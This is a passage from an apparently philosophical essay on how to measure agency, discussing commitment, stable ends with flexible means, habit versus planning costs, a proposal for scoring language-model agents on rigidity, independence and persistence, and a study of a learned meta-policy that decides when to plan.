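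So the mouse adapts when it chooses its policy, although the policy allows no adaptation. Similarly, the resolute chooser adopts the plan to drink because of what the billionaire will pay for, and she wouldn't adopt it if he paid people for intending not to drink. A tester can detect this adaptation with the counterfactual test if she treats the decision to commit as the policy and changes what commitment leads to, but not if she looks only at what happens after the tunnel is blocked.

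This is the best reply to the cases of commitment, and it works well when someone chose the commitment for its effects. But it can be too easy to apply, since almost any rigid behaviour could have some earlier adaptive process behind it. So a defender has to say who or what made the commitment, and name a change that would have led them not to make it. In the case of the mouse with the inborn habit, the commitment came from its breeding rather than from the mouse itself.

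The reply also has trouble with people who keep their word because they think they should. Someone who promised a dying friend to look after his garden may keep the promise whatever the consequences. She didn't adopt a policy of keeping promises for its effects, and she might stick to it even if it made her worse off in the long run. It would be strange to conclude that she has less agency than someone who keeps promises only when that is a profitable policy. She still adapts how she keeps the promise. If the garden floods, she digs a drain, and if she falls ill, she pays someone to water the plants.

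### Flexible means and stable ends

The woman with the garden changes what she does so that she can keep pursuing the same goal. A commuter does the same when she takes another road to work because her usual one is closed. If she instead went to the beach whenever her usual road was closed, her behaviour would change even more, but she would no longer be trying to get to work. Measures that count any change of behaviour don't distinguish between taking another road and going to the beach.

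Boddy and Joseph propose scoring language-model agents by preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence, which gives stability a much larger role. A rigid system, as they define it, keeps the same preferences and decision patterns across tasks, whatever the immediate task requires. An independent system makes reasonable assumptions instead of repeatedly asking for clarification. A persistent system changes its strategy when it meets obstacles but keeps its goal.

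On this proposal, the program that takes on every opinion would have very little agency, despite having the highest possible plasticity. Preference rigidity also conflicts with retargetability, a grade from MacDermott and colleagues that is higher for systems that switch to new goals.

The ranking is only partly reversed, because an agent scores higher on goal persistence when it adapts its strategy. But preference rigidity, as Boddy and Joseph define it, also includes a preference for certain ways of solving problems. Writing every program in the same language, even when the task clearly calls for another, would raise an agent's rigidity score and lower its persistence score. Measuring rigidity only in a system's ends would avoid this conflict, but it would require separating the system's ends from its means.

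Boddy and Joseph hope to measure the three dimensions inside a model. They would train a probe for each dimension on its internal activity during tasks with many steps, then use a second probe to push the activity up or down:

- h ← h + αv

Here h is the model's internal activity at some layer, v is a direction for a property such as persistence, and α sets the size of the push. A controller would adjust α until the first probe gave the desired reading. They suggest that an agent running critical infrastructure might have low rigidity and little independence but high persistence. Adjusting the properties this way assumes that the model represents all three separately enough to change one without changing the others.

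An agent can be retargetable and still have stable ends. A good taxi driver will take a passenger anywhere, but won't change the destination because a road is closed. She can adopt many goals, and she keeps the one she has until she gets a relevant reason to change it. The mouse in the tunnel could likewise be capable of pursuing either cheese or water, and still keep pursuing whichever one it is after.

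But ends shouldn't be completely stable either. Chai and Railton point out that people and other natural agents form and modify their final goals as well as the steps towards them. Someone who gives up a career after finding that it makes her miserable isn't showing weak agency. She may have had a deeper goal all along, such as a good life, and the career was a means to it. But if we always assume a deeper goal, every change of end becomes a change of means, and "stable ends" no longer excludes anything.

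### Habit and the cost of thinking

A skilled driver on a familiar road pays little attention to steering, and a skilled pianist would play badly if she thought about each finger. Like a rat that presses a lever out of habit, they adapt less from moment to moment than a beginner who works everything out. But they seem to have more control over the result than the beginner does.

Part of the reason is that thinking takes effort. Suppose that the effort of planning is equivalent to losing c pieces of cheese on each trial, and that a sign points to the side where the cheese usually is. If the sign points right on a fraction f of trials, the planning mouse averages 0.7 − c and the mouse with a fixed habit of going right averages 0.3 + 0.4f. Planning is better only if c is less than 0.4(1 − f). If the sign points right on 95% of trials, c has to be less than 0.02. A third mouse could do better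 than both by glancing at the sign and planning only when it had changed.

#### Learning when to plan

Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, trained a system to make this kind of choice. It has a reactive policy, which gives an action at once, and a slower planner, which searches ahead with an accurate model of the world. A meta-policy selects which one to use.

They tested it on five tasks: pushing boxes onto targets, fetching a key to open a door, moving a robot arm around obstacles, getting through a maze, and steering around objects in an open space. The reactive policy consisted of four neural networks that had learned to imitate the planner, but only on half of the layouts. Each action took one unit of time, and planning k steps ahead took another 0.5k units. The meta-policy could choose a short, medium or long plan, and had to carry out the whole plan before choosing again.

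The meta-policy's inputs were the networks' uncertainty, the distance to the goal, and its previous choice, for each of its last four decisions. They did not include the layout. Labiosa and Hanna trained it with reinforcement learning to reach the goal in as little time as possible. The table gives the average total time for planning and acting, so lower is better.

| Task | Learned choice | Best fixed rule | Always react | Reactive share of choices |
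|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 24.3 | 44.7 | 133.0 | 44% |
| Key and door | 25.1 | 27.2 | 135.2 | 24% |
| Robot arm | 12.2 | 30.0 | 132.4 | 77% |
| Maze | 19.3 | 24.5 | 56.2 | 51% |
| Open space | 39.6 | 41.2 | 140.8 | 20% |

The best fixed rule was to always make plans of one particular length, and the learned choice beat it on every task, though only slightly on two. The system also planned less when planning took longer. When Labiosa and Hanna removed the uncertainty score, the average time over the five tasks rose from 24.1 to 36.8, so detecting when the quick responses were unreliable helped a good deal.

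In another experiment, on three of the tasks, the reactive networks kept training on the planner's choices. Whenever the system planned in an unfamiliar layout, it gave the networks examples to learn from. As the networks improved and became less uncertain, the system planned less and less, until it relied entirely on reactive control.

If we measured agency by how much a system plans, a system that planned less as it got better at reaching its goals would count as losing agency. A defender of adaptation can do better by measuring what the system could do if circumstances changed. A skilled driver who usually drives by habit still counts as adaptive because she would start paying attention if a child ran into the road.

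We don't know whether the trained system keeps such a reserve, because Labiosa and Hanna haven't tested whether it would return to planning if its reactive policy got worse. They also gave the planner a perfect model, which real systems rarely have. Uncertainty is also better at detecting unfamiliar scenes than familiar ones where actions have new effects. If the ice got worse but the three squares looked the same, four networks trained on the old ice might all confidently agree on going right. The meta-policy could still detect a lack of progress toward the goal, but only after some of its moves had gone wrong.
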